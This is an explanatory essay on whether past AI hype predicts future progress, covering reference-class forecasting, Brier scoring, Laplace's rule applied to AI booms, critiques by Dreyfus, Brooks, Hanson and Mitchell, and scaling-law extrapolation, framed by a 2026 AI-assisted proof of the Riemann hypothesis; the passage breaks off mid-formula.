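# Does past AI hype predict the future of AI? Choosing reference classes from the record of earlier demonstrations

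## What a reference class is and what counts as a demonstration

Since artificial intelligence (AI) got its name around a summer workshop in 1956, researchers have announced much of their progress through public demonstrations, such as a program beating a champion or proving a theorem. Some demonstrations led to a long line of useful work, but others led to very little, and more than once a wave of enthusiasm ended in funding cuts. Anyone who uses this record to judge what the latest demonstration means for the future of AI must decide which past cases to compare it with. Forecasters call this set of cases a *reference class*.

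A demonstration from November 2026 shows how much depends on that decision. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI system. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. By the next day independent mathematicians had run it through several checking programs and confirmed that every step was valid.

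Two days after the announcement, two commentators compared the proof with different precedents. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, thought the result was amazing and compared it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Marcus sees Deep Blue as special-purpose brute force that changed little outside chess. He expects the same here, because Alpöge steered the work for months and because Claude could draw on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics, while medicine and business have nothing like either. The mathematical statistician Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, compared the proof with the previous twelve months of AI, which had brought great advances in mathematics, software engineering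 and cybersecurity. Those skills overlap heavily with the skills needed for AI research, so Häggström takes the proof as a sign that AI could, within months, be good enough at that research to start a spiral of self-improvement.

Someone who is sure that a board game is the right comparison still has to choose which game. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Yates (2026) likened the proof to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled expert players in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The choice matters because the machinery of the chess computer Deep Blue was not extended beyond chess, while AlphaGo's makers developed its method into a program that also taught itself chess and shogi.

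### Forecasting from similar cases

The idea of forecasting from a reference class owes much to a textbook project that Kahneman describes in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school course on judgment and decision making. After a year's work he asked each member to write down, privately, how long the draft would still take, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Fox's own guess had been about two years, like the others', although he alone knew the record of earlier teams. The team carried on, the book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman calls the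 close match between the record and the outcome a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method. In his account, a well-chosen class gives a rough estimate, which the forecaster then adjusts for what is known about the case.

The team had taken the *inside view*, forecasting from the details of its own project: the chapters it had finished and those it had left to write. Fox's answer supplied the *outside view*, a forecast from similar past cases. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) drew this distinction in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency, calling the two approaches "internal" and "external". They also explained why the internal approach tends towards optimism. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but there are many of them. With ten independent hazards of 10% each, the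 chance that at least one occurs is about 65%, and people don't intuitively combine the probabilities this way.

Their remedy gives the expert's impression some weight. Suppose an editor loves a manuscript and expects it to sell 50,000 copies, while books of its type sell 5,000 on average. The right forecast would be 50,000 if editors' impressions predicted sales perfectly, and 5,000 if they predicted nothing. Between these extremes, the forecast should start at the class average and move towards the impression only as far as impressions have proved informative. If that is a fifth of the way, the forecast is 5,000 + 0.2 × 45,000 = 14,000. Likewise, how far an observer impressed by an AI demonstration should move from the class average depends on how well such impressions have predicted later progress.

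The planning scholar Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the outside view into a routine for construction projects, with three steps:

1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

The UK Department for Transport adopted the method in 2004. For roads, Flyvbjerg's class held 172 completed projects. Half had overrun their budgets by no more than about 15%, and four fifths by no more than 32%. A planner with a £100 million estimate for a new road should therefore budget £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £132 million for an 80% chance. The planner should not adjust these figures for the particular road without evidence of being better at estimating than the people who planned the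 other 172.

Even here, the choice of class changes the answer. The 80% allowance for rail is 57%, and the department classes guided buses on wheels as road projects and guided buses on tracks as rail projects, so two bus schemes with the same £100 million estimate get budgets of £132 million and £157 million. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it gets worse as good precedents become scarce. Flyvbjerg concedes that classes are harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies and that the outside view may miss outcomes that have no precedent. Kahneman and Tversky thought that some questions, such as when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found, had little or no relevant record to use.

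The Riemann proof was unprecedented. A forecast based only on the 167 years without a proof would have put the chance of one in 2026 below one in a hundred. People with more information also failed to predict it. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many users don't update their old forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026.

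### Demonstrations, booms and lasting progress

To apply the three steps to AI, we need to know what to count. Here, a *demonstration* is a public showing of an AI system doing something new, either arranged by its makers or run by outsiders as a test. The distinction matters because makers choose what to show. *Hype* is the extent to which people's claims or expectations about a system exceed what the evidence supports. Flyvbjerg attributes builders' false forecasts to honest optimism and to deliberate misstatement to win funds. Both can also affect what people tell investors when they show them an AI system.

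A *boom* is a period of several years when funding, attention and forecasts for AI rise together. By the usual dating there have been three: 1956 to about 1973, the early 1980s, and the 2010s to now. An *AI winter* is the fall in funding and interest after a boom. A winter shows that funders lost patience, but it is weaker evidence that the work they funded was poor.

A demonstration counts as *lasting progress* if it passes either of two tests. The first is whether outsiders can later get reliable results on the task its makers showed, and the second is whether the method goes on to do much more. Deep Blue passes the first, since an ordinary phone can now run a chess program that beats any human player. It does poorly on the second, which is the part of its record that Marcus has in mind.

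Whether a demonstration counts as a success depends as much on when it is judged as on the test used. In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy showed reporters the perceptron, a program that learned, after about fifty trials, to tell cards with a mark on the left from cards with a mark on the right. It learned by adjusting the strengths of its connections whenever it made a mistake. Five years later, in 1963, nobody outside research relied on a perceptron for daily work, and researchers had no good way to train one with several layers of adjustable connections. By 2008, fifty years after the demonstration, banks had been reading handwritten cheques with many-layered descendants of the perceptron for about a decade, although many researchers still preferred other methods. Today such networks underlie nearly every leading AI system. The perceptron demonstration therefore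 counts as a failure after five years but a success after fifty, and the base rate, the share of cases in a class that turned out a given way, also depends on when the cases are judged. Recent demonstrations can only be judged on their early results, so a table that mixes old and new cases without dates will make the new ones look worse than they may prove to be.

### Four questions inside the word "hype"

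Someone who dismisses a demonstration as hype may be denying that the system can do the task at all, that it can do it reliably, that many people will use it, or that it brings us closer to human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. For the Riemann proof, the answer is different for each of these four claims.

A demonstration settles whether a system can do a task at all, provided the task is specified. Marcus doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. Alpöge, whom Mowshowitz quotes at length, says that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The case shows that an expert with Claude can find the proof, but not what Claude can do without an expert.

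One success doesn't establish reliability, because it doesn't show how many attempts failed. OpenAI, another AI company, had released about 700 mathematical results at once in October, so the proof was not an isolated fluke, but calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many problems the systems failed to solve. On wide use, Marcus cites a journalist's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis does not help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. That could be true even while AI research speeds up.

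Williams sets out two possibilities for human-level AI. The proof may be a sign that machines far beyond human ability are close. Or the intelligence it required may not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case AI would solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

Marcus and Häggström are thus partly answering different questions, one about usefulness across the economy and the other about research on AI itself. Where they do disagree, the dispute is narrower than whether Deep Blue or a year of advances is the better comparison. Marcus holds that much of the success came from formal checking, which is straightforward in mathematics and difficult elsewhere. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods to carry over to anything one can definitely test, including the improvement of AI. Both think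 the methods are limited to what can be tested, but they disagree about how much that covers. A closer look at how AI researchers test their ideas would do more to settle that than more examples like Deep Blue.

### Scoring a forecast

To find out whose choice of comparison works better, we need a way to score forecasts. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments, had given a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, a list that includes the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of 2026. If the question counts Alpöge's proof as a solution, that forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A 50% forecast would have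 scored 0.25.

One bad score proves little, however. Imagine ten questions, of which exactly one turns out yes.

| Probabilities stated | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0.25 |
| 0% on every question | 0.10 |
| 10% on every question | 0.09 |
| 60% on the event that happened, 5% on each of the others | 0.018 |

The forecaster who said 10% throughout scored 0.81 on one question and still did well overall. That forecaster was also *calibrated*, which means that events given an X% chance happen X% of the time, as defined on the forecasting page of the discussion site LessWrong. Most people are overconfident, and things they call 99% certain often happen much less frequently than that. Anyone who always states the base rate of the right class will be calibrated over the long run, but will never identify which of the ten events is coming. The forecaster in the last row identified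 it, which takes knowledge of the individual cases, the inside view.

LessWrong's page also treats a score above 0.25 as worse than random, since a person who answers 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25. Scoring below that is easy when the events are rare. In the table, a person who believes that nothing will ever happen scores 0.10. Two forecasters' scores are therefore comparable only on the same questions, and a sceptic scored mainly on rare events will look good for reasons that have little to do with insight. A forecast of human-level AI by 2040 cannot be scored before then unless human-level AI arrives sooner, so existing track records come from questions with nearer dates.

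## The argument from past AI booms

People who doubt today's forecasts about AI often take the earlier AI booms as their reference class. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University have argued this way for years. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus supplied much of the reasoning in the 1960s. In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied it to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. None of them wrote the argument out in premises, but their combined case runs roughly as follows:

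1. AI has gone through repeated booms, and in each one well-qualified people forecast enormous change within years or a few decades.
2. What convinced people each time was mainly a set of demonstrations, in which machines did things that no machine had done before.
3. Each time the forecasts failed, and then interest and funding fell.
4. The failures had a common cause: a demonstration usually covers the easy part of a problem, and success there tells us little about the rest.
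5. The present boom also rests on impressive demonstrations, and people in every boom had reasons to think that theirs was the exception.
6. Therefore the present forecasts of enormous change will probably fail as well.

Someone who accepts the argument from past AI booms can still expect human-level AI in the long run. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), for example, Hanson thinks human-level AI is at least a century away but expects it to be a large part of the world when it comes.

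### Why its holders expect a repeat

For Brooks, the sheer length of the record matters. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, lists 28 entries under the heading "Some of the AI Hype Cycles that I Have Seen". The list begins with a 1943 model of nerve cells and ends with generative AI in 2023 and with humanoid robots and AI agents in 2024. Many ideas come round more than once. Neural networks appear six times, self-driving cars and reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards) four times each, and AI agents three times. Even the revolution in medicine appears twice, once for early knowledge-based systems and once for Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

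Brooks (1988) had noticed the pattern decades earlier. In *AI: great expectations*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, he wrote that the boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from interviews with human specialists, had just turned to bust. "With every bust there is a new boom", he added, and he identified the new one as neural networks, for which people were already writing business plans.

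In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), Brooks argues that people who see an AI system perform one task wildly overestimate its ability at related tasks, because they judge machines as they would judge a person. A person who talks fluently about a subject can usually reason about it too, so a fluent chatbot seems fit for any office job. Likewise, people expect a humanoid robot to do whatever humans do with their bodies.

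Hanson counts fewer and larger cycles. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, recorded when the language model GPT-3 was still new, he describes a burst of interest and alarm roughly every 30 years. He dates these bursts to the 1910s, 1930s, 1960s, 1980s and 2010s, and adds one from the 1820s, when people feared that industrial revolution machines would take all the jobs. He joined the 1980s burst himself, leaving the University of Chicago for Silicon Valley in 1984 because he believed newspaper forecasts about AI. If such forecasts have failed five times, he reasons, the chance that they come true this time is "maybe no more than one in five". He adds that a one-in-five chance could still deserve attention.

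Hanson also has an economic reason to discount demonstrations. In *This AI boom will also bust* (2016), he asks the reader to imagine an invention that improves only the very largest pipes. Its demonstrations would be dramatic and get media coverage, but the total gain would be modest because most of the value of pipes lies in the many small ones. Deep learning looked to him like that invention. It needed a great deal of data and scarce specialists, while most companies needed only simple predictions from small, well-cleaned datasets. He compared this with a 2013 estimate that computers put 47% of US jobs at risk, perhaps within a decade or two. Even if self-driving vehicles replaced most drivers within a few decades, Hanson wrote, that would be an ordinary rate of automation by historical standards. To clearly exceed that rate, ten more occupations of that size would have to be automated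 in the same period.

The pipe comparison fitted the deep learning of 2016 better than it fits today's language models, because a small firm or a single person can now use such a model without data or specialists of their own. That doesn't settle whether language models will reshape the whole economy in two decades, and Hanson's test of eleven occupations is still a fair way to judge that.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

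Dreyfus made his case during the first AI boom, when there were no earlier ones to point to. In his RAND Corporation paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he looked at separate areas of research and found that each had "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties".

Dreyfus used chess as his model case. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board and beat a beginner. The next year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. Simon then wrote a chess program with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw and described it as good in the opening, and other scholars soon told audiences that machines played a good game. In October 1960 the program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus wrote that nine years after Los Alamos, the only improvement seemed to be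 that a machine now played poorly on a full-sized board.

The geometry program that Herbert Gelernter described in 1959 followed a similar pattern. It found a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and W. Ross Ashby, a leading authority in the field, wrote that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that historians credit the proof to Pappus, around the year 300. Gelernter had also predicted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, which did not happen.

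Dreyfus took his general diagnosis from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation. Researchers in that field solved many problems in the first few years and felt that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were much harder. Bar-Hillel called their reasoning the *first-step fallacy*. Dreyfus (2012) explains in *A History of First Step Fallacies* that the idea of a first step assumes a successful last step. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

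A person who commits the fallacy reasons badly from an early success but may still be right about where the work will lead. Dreyfus therefore needed a separate argument that the approach of the 1960s could not reach its goal, and most of his 1965 paper is devoted to it. He held that people use at least three abilities that step-by-step programs lack: keeping track of things at the edge of attention, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He distinguished four kinds of intelligent activity and thought programs could do well in two of them. Major progress in the other two, he wrote, would have to wait for a different sort of computer, of which the human brain was the only known example.

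AI researchers mostly ignored or ridiculed Dreyfus's paper. In a reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) made fun of a claim that a computer could hardly move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. But Dreyfus was right that programs built from hand-written rules would stall on the tasks he named. Progress on those tasks came mainly from neural networks, which learn from examples and were loosely inspired by the brain. But neural networks run on ordinary digital hardware, so his conclusion was wrong if he meant that no digital computer could do those tasks.

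### Mitchell's version for deep learning

In 2021 the argument needed updating, because neural networks had succeeded where rules had failed. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, begins with self-driving cars. Several companies had promised them for 2020, and Elon Musk had said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million cars with full self-driving software within a year. Mitchell then describes four mistakes that lead people to expect too much:

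- They treat success on a narrow task as a step along a continuous road to general intelligence, which is the first-step fallacy again.
- They assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines. In fact machines found chess easier than walking down a crowded pavement, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec.
- They give programs and tests the names of human abilities, such as "reading comprehension", and then take a high score to mean that the machine has the ability.
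- They suppose that intelligence can exist in a brain or a computer alone, without a body.

Mitchell also reports that a deep learning network may learn a *shortcut*, a statistical regularity in its training data that yields correct answers for the wrong reasons, and then fail when the situation changes. Mitchell saw this as the same brittleness that had made expert systems fail, and judged that the cycle of springs and winters was "likely to continue".

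Some of the paper's examples are out of date. It lists conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected, and these are now ordinary products. Its point about the second mistake has held up better. If mathematics comes more easily to machines than to people, then on Mitchell's account the Riemann proof is no surprise, and it is little evidence of when a robot will be able to clean a house.

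### What people promised in the earlier booms

The argument's historical premises are often stated more strongly, as the claim that people promised human-level AI during past booms and failed to deliver it. Muehlhauser (2016) tested this claim in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know whether to trust current forecasts less because of past hype. He read several histories of AI and tracked down the original text of many famous predictions.

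The strong form holds up fairly well for the first boom. In his 1957 talk Simon said that the range of problems machines could handle would "in a visible future" match the range of the human mind. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that if anyone built a really useful artificial brain within a century, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. Good expected such a machine to design a better one, and so on, until people no longer needed to work. By 1970 his guess had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

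However, Muehlhauser found that people often exaggerate this record. His first example is Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. Mitchell quotes it as a plain case of overconfidence. In the original, Simon goes on to say that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, which makes Muehlhauser doubt that he meant human-level AI. This context softens Simon's forecast about jobs but not his forecast about capability. He was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which people keep the work where they are least inferior, even if machines can do all of it.

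Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, can be quoted as evidence of either hype or caution in the early 1960s. Mitchell quotes him in 1961 confidently expecting something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser quotes him saying in a panel discussion that same year that attempts to simulate thought had met with "but qualified success" and that tasks such as pattern recognition might need a new type of computer. In 1963 Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

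The most extravagant quotation of the period may be false. In 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at a laboratory in Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office, although the team was changing computers at the time and had shown him nothing. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when according to the historian Daniel Crevier it could barely manage a straight corridor. Minsky may have misremembered or regretted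 his words, but Darrach's article contains so many errors that it is weak evidence that he said them.

A 1972 survey captured a wider range of opinion than the predictions of famous researchers. It asked 67 British and American computer scientists, working in or near the field, when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022, which was too early. Still, nearly three quarters expected it to take longer than the 20 years that people now remember being predicted, and the largest group correctly said more than 50 years.

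The second boom fits the strong form much less well. It was mainly about expert systems, which companies bought to do particular jobs. The first commercial success, a program called R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Sales and investment across the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser could find only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and all three came from extrapolating computer power. He calls the evidence mixed. Mitchell, for instance, describes the US Strategic Computing Initiative as funding progress towards general AI, and Japan's Fifth Generation project also had very broad aims. But the claim that experts in the 1980s promised human-level AI within a few years is mostly wrong.

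Many experts warned against hype. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* that he feared romantic expectations would again end in disappointment. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, Drew McDermott and other senior researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" to describe what they wanted to prevent. They feared that funding would collapse and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. This happened about five years later. When Mitchell finished a doctorate in 1990, advisers recommended leaving the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

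Insiders are giving warnings again. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter Brooks chaired for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, reports that 79% of the researchers who answered disagreed that the public perception of AI matches its reality. Only 36% of those surveyed answered these questions, and people who dislike hype were probably more likely to do so. The warning of 1984 came true, but warnings are a poor guide to timing. In January 2024, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, a Los Angeles Times article, quoted Brooks saying that a new AI winter might be "just around the corner", and nearly three years later it had not come.

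### How many booms were there?

The corrected history can be turned into a number with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If something has succeeded *s* times in *n* attempts, the rule puts the chance of success next time at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The formula comes from treating every possible success rate, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start, and then giving more weight to the rates that fit the record. For a record of *n* failures, a success rate *p* gets a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, since that is the chance of failing *n* times in a row. The average success rate under these weights is

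∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = [1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))] ÷ [1 / (n + 1)] = 1 / (n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result depends on how many past booms there were. If "success" means that a boom produced human-level AI, then none succeeded, but historians and sceptics count the booms differently.

| Earlier cases | Number of failures | Chance for the present boom |
|---|---|---|
| Only the boom of 1956–73, since its leaders did forecast human-level AI | 1 | 33% |
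| The two booms in the usual dating | 2 | 25% |
| Hanson's bursts of the 1910s, 1930s, 1960s and 1980s | 4 | 17% |
| Hanson's four and the 1820s | 5 | 14% |
| Brooks's list up to 2022 | 25 | 4% |

Hanson's "no more than one in five" falls in the middle of the table. The figures at the two ends differ by a factor of nine, even though everyone agrees about what happened.

Longer counts of past AI booms are not necessarily more careful. Hanson's bursts of the 1820s, 1910s and 1930s took place before programmable electronic computers or a field called AI existed, so they belong to the class of public alarms about machines. Most of Brooks's entries are research fashions, such as David Marr's theory of vision from 1979, and few of them brought a general rise in funding and forecasts. Several also fall within a single boom. If the ideas of the 1960s all disappointed for one reason, such as slow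 computers, their failures count as one piece of evidence.

Even the usual count of two AI winters is a convention. Some historians start the first winter in 1973, when the Lighthill report led the British government to withdraw most of its support for AI research. Russell and Norvig, in their standard textbook, date the disillusionment from 1966, when an official committee reported that machine translation had failed. Nils Nilsson, who worked in the field throughout, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of applications kept overall funding up.

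Laplace's rule also starts from a generous assumption. With no record, *n* is 0, so someone using the rule in 1956 would have given the first boom a 50% chance of producing human-level AI. Someone who would have started at 10% can use 1 / (n + 10) instead, which gives 8% after two failures and 3% after 25. With so few booms, the starting point affects the forecast about as much as the history does.

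A deeper problem is that the rule gives every boom the same chance of success, although later booms build on earlier ones. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 Samsung phone was 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Failures on an IBM 704 are therefore weaker evidence about much larger computers than the rule assumes. But nobody knows how much computing power or understanding human-level AI requires, so better equipment alone doesn't show that the present boom is close to achieving it.

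### Entries on the list that led somewhere

So far "success" has meant human-level AI, which is a hard standard for a research idea. If it means lasting progress, some of the same 25 entries on Brooks's list succeeded. One is backpropagation, a method from the 1980s boom that works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. It solved the problem that had held back the perceptron, how to train several layers at once, and developers still use it to train nearly all leading AI systems. Another is deep learning, which by 2021 was behind the major advances in speech recognition, translation, image recognition and protein folding, as Mitchell acknowledges.

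With these two successes, Laplace's rule gives (2 + 1) / (25 + 2), or 11%. Three more entries have a good claim to count as successes: Deep Blue, AlphaGo and the commercial self-driving cars that now carry paying passengers. Including them makes five successes and raises the figure to 22%. Someone who also counts the three earliest neural-network entries, as steps toward deep learning, has eight successes and gets 33%. The same 25 cases give anywhere from 4% to 33%, depending on what counts as success.

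Brooks does not dispute that such progress happened. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he writes that neural networks took about sixty years of research and that people declared them dead many times along the way. His 1988 column made fun of Edmund Berkeley, who in 1949 imagined computers that would act as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists, and of a Stanford professor who in 1962 seemed to predict that people would soon program computers in plain English. When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he called both men "directionally right", noting that machines now transcribe and translate, and that writing programs from English instructions is one of the most consistently successful uses of language models.

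Brooks still thinks the forecasts were unjustified at the time. Stanford professor Bernard Widrow had a machine with 102 adjustable connections and was planning one with 1,500. Brooks estimates that the task needed more than a billion times as many, along with decades of work by thousands of researchers. Simon's 1957 predictions were also premature. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion thirty years after Simon's deadline. Simon had also given computers until 1967 to discover and prove an important new theorem. The Riemann proof meets that description, 59 years late, if one allows for an expert's help.

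The earlier booms are therefore much better evidence against short deadlines than against the underlying ideas. An investor who needs a return within five years should take the record of Simon and Widrow as a warning, but a government that dropped neural networks in 1970 because of it would have given up on the approach that eventually worked.

### "This time is different"

Defenders of present forecasts reply that the current boom differs from earlier ones in important ways. One kind of system, the neural network, now handles language, images, games and science, whereas researchers in the 1960s wrote a separate program for each task. Computers are millions of times faster, and customers are paying for the products.

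Brooks and Hanson answer that people in every boom had reasons of this kind. In the 1960s many AI researchers believed that chess contained the essence of intelligence, and that a machine that mastered it could soon do anything. Widrow expected a new kind of computer because people would teach it by example instead of programming it, which is also how people describe language models today. In the 1980s there were paying customers too. DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and another 500 in development, and the governments of Japan, the United States and Britain funded large programmes. When a reader of Brooks's August 2026 essay suggested that generative AI might spread faster than the car did, he replied that everyone had made this mistake in all his examples, and that it came from a wish to live in a special time.

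Brooks's reply would apply equally to a boom that really was different, since people in that boom would also say so. The claim to be different is therefore no evidence either way, and the question is whether the boom differs in ways we can observe. Hanson accepts this and names signs to look for. He told the Future of Life Institute that if a revolution were coming, investors would bid up the price of computers and of the companies that own the key software, and specialists' wages would rise. Automation would speed up or reach new kinds of jobs. Above all, customers would pay to use the new systems.

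At the time, he found little of this. Technology shares had risen less in the previous decade than in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. He had studied about 900 kinds of US jobs from 1999 to 2019 and found no change in the rate of automation or in the features that made a job likely to be automated. He had also bet a colleague that products based on models like GPT-3 would bring in less than a billion dollars over about ten years. Their sales have since far exceeded that, so the present boom has passed his test by the sign he considered most direct.

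Several things in the record of 2025 and 2026 have no counterpart in an earlier boom:

- *Results that experts could not dismiss.* Dreyfus needed only a little library work to show that the celebrated geometry proof was 1,600 years old. The Riemann proof was new, and it held up when outsiders checked it.
- *Use by the general public.* The readers of *Life* had to take Darrach's word for what Shakey could do. Today anyone with a phone can try a leading system. Brooks's panel thinks that most people nevertheless lack the tools to judge the claims about it, because for many of them generative AI is their first contact with the field.
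- *Driverless cars in daily service.* Three of the four self-driving entries on Brooks's list ended with demonstrations. In the fourth, the company Waymo runs a taxi service without drivers and has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Brooks rides in them, and complains that one recently left him in the wrong place.
- *The amount of money.* The whole AI industry reached billions of dollars in 1988, while by 2025 each of the big technology companies was spending tens of billions on generative AI.

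The spending is the weakest of these as evidence of success, since it measures what investors hope for. It also increases the losses if they are wrong, and Brooks expects people to regret how much capital they have put in. But a fall in investment would not show that the technology had failed. Brooks's panel describes hype with a five-stage curve from the consulting firm Gartner, in which a peak of inflated expectations leads to a trough of disillusionment and then a plateau of productivity.

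The other three bear on the claim that demonstrations cover only the easy part of a problem. That was true of the triangle proof and of chess on a small board, but the Riemann hypothesis was not an easy part of mathematics. The old demonstrations have therefore become a poor comparison for forecasts about research and programming, though they remain a good one for humanoid robots. Brooks points out that the makers of these robots train them mostly on videos and recorded hand movements, with almost no data on touch, which skilled handling depends on. He calls the grasping in the robots' videos a first-draft cartoon of manipulation. The hard part of the problem is still unsolved, as it was for the translation researchers Bar-Hillel described.

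## The argument from measured trends in present systems

Even if the chess programs of 1960 are a poor guide to today's language models, researchers can still compare those models with their recent predecessors. They can measure each new model on similar tasks, plot the results against time and extend the line, a method known as *trend extrapolation*. Supporters of this method do not have to choose between Deep Blue, AlphaGo and expert systems as precedents, because their reference class consists of earlier stretches of the same trend.

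### Why a trend can be steadier than the inventions behind it

The argument draws on other technologies. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. He later changed this to every two years, and chipmakers kept roughly to that pace for decades. Nobody could have listed the necessary inventions in advance, but thousands of engineers were working on many improvements at once, so when one idea failed another usually made up for it. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) tested trend forecasts on the cost histories of 53 technologies by cutting each history off at various past dates, extending the trend, and comparing the forecast with what happened next. A simple model of steady average progress plus random shocks worked well, and it predicted how fast errors would grow as forecasts reached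 further ahead.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and measured each one's *loss*, its error in predicting the next word of a text it had not seen. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added computing power, data or connections. It was proportional to C^(−0.05), where *C* is computing power, so ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, whether the model is small or large. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) later found a better way to divide computing power between model size and data, but the smooth curves remained. A developer can thus estimate from small, cheap models how well a large one will predict text. Every extrapolation also requires a step from the quantity researchers measured to the thing people care about. Here, the formula doesn't give the loss at which a model can write a working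 program, so researchers have to measure that ability separately.

### A worked extrapolation

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it, and then finds the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. This length is the system's 50% *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with results that a computer can check. The AI system attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve of the form

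p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

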